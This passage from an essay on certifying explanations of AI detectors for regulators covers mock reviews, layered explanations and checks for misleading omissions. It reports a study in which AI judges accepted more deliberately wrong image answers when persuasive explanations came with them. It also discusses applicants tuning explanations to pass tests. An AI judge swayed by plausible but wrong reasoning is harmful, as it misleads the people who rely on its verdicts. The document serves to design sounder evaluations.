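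Language models used in place of the users might approve misleading explanations that a test with people should catch. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), fourteen AI judges rejected an average of 84% of intentionally wrong answers to questions about images when they saw no explanation, but only 77% when a persuasive explanation accompanied the answer. The judges could answer 93.2% of the same questions correctly themselves.

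### Tuning the explanation to the test

An applicant that knows the test can, without lying, choose an explanation that passes it. Bordt and colleagues applied four explanation methods to the same prediction for the same person and got markedly different explanations. For one person in a German credit dataset, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations. Changing the reference data a method compares against could move almost all the attribution from one feature to another.

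The authority can limit this freedom by requiring the applicant to name its method, settings and reference data before it learns which faults the test contains, and by planting new faults for each trial. An applicant might still tune its maps to reveal many kinds of planted fault, but that would improve the maps as long as the planted faults resembled natural ones.

Bordt and colleagues go further, arguing that once an examiner can query the system, the provider's explanations become redundant and the examiner should design her own tests. This is good advice for the final decision, but an explanation may still suggest a test that the examiner would not have thought of. An authority can use the explanation to choose what to test and then base its verdict on the results.

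### Measuring what a regulator understands

A regulator's understanding is hard to observe because a review takes months and often has no known right answer. If an authority approves a detector and no collision follows, it may have understood the evidence well or been lucky. Asking reviewers whether they understood is also unreliable, because they may be confident and still wrong, like the data scientists who missed an obvious fault shown in an accurate chart.

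Mock applications avoid part of this problem because the people who prepare them know which detectors are faulty. The scoring must count both faulty detectors approved and sound ones rejected, since if half the detectors are faulty, a specialist who rejects everything will catch every fault but be right only half the time. Reviewers should also explain their verdicts, because rejecting a detector for the wrong reason would not help the applicant repair it.

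The sample will remain small. If ten specialists each judge the same 12 applications, the 120 verdicts still come from only ten people and a dozen files. A two-day mock review also can't reproduce a year of meetings and follow-up questions. The result could show that a type of summary regularly misleads specialists, which would be enough to reject that type, but it would be weaker evidence that a real review will succeed.

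### Layers from one verified source

Separate explanations for five audiences could contradict one another. A layered explanation avoids this by deriving every version from one record, which might contain the images, the detector's outputs, the software version, and the map, along with the method and settings used to produce it. The engineer would work with the whole record, the authority would start from a summary linked to it, and the injured pedestrian would see one image with two or three sentences.

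*Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) describes a system, XstrAI, that works along these lines. It puts the attribution scores for a prediction on a fixed "ExplanationCard". One AI agent then selects and organises the evidence for a particular audience, another writes the explanation, and a third reviews it. The explanations differed clearly between audiences and stayed close to the scores on the card. However, those for patients put features that a patient could act on ahead of features with higher scores. This order may be sensible, but a patient could easily assume that the first feature had the most influence on the prediction, so the text should include the rule for ordering them. The paper calls for larger studies with people.

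A simplified explanation needs its own check because it can mislead even if every word is true. Suppose the detector reports a person with a score of 0.80 and its threshold is 0.60. Erasing the person lowers the score by 0.44, erasing the crosswalk stripes lowers it by 0.24, and erasing a shadow lowers it by 0.12. The sentence "the detector responded mainly to the person's shape" is accurate, but it omits that without the stripes the score would be 0.56 and the detector would miss the person.

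One way to catch harmful omissions is to erase everything the short version leaves out, all at once, and check whether the detector still gives the same answer. A version that mentions the person and the stripes passes, because the score without the shadow is 0.68. The version that mentions only the person fails. To catch invented statements, the applicant could also link each statement to an entry in the record, much as developers of conventional software link each line of code to a requirement.

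Another check is to give one group of readers the short version and another group the full record, then ask both the same question, such as whether the detector would have found the person away from the crosswalk. If the first group mostly says yes and the second mostly says no, the simplification has removed something important. Winikoff and colleagues' scoresheet includes a question on whether explanations state how far they generalise, and a sentence such as "this applies only to people on crosswalks" might be enough to correct the first group's error.

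Because every layer draws on one source, an unfaithful map in the record will give the engineer, the authority and the pedestrian consistent but false accounts of what the detector did. As with an accident recorder, someone other than the applicant must be able to check the map against the original images and software.
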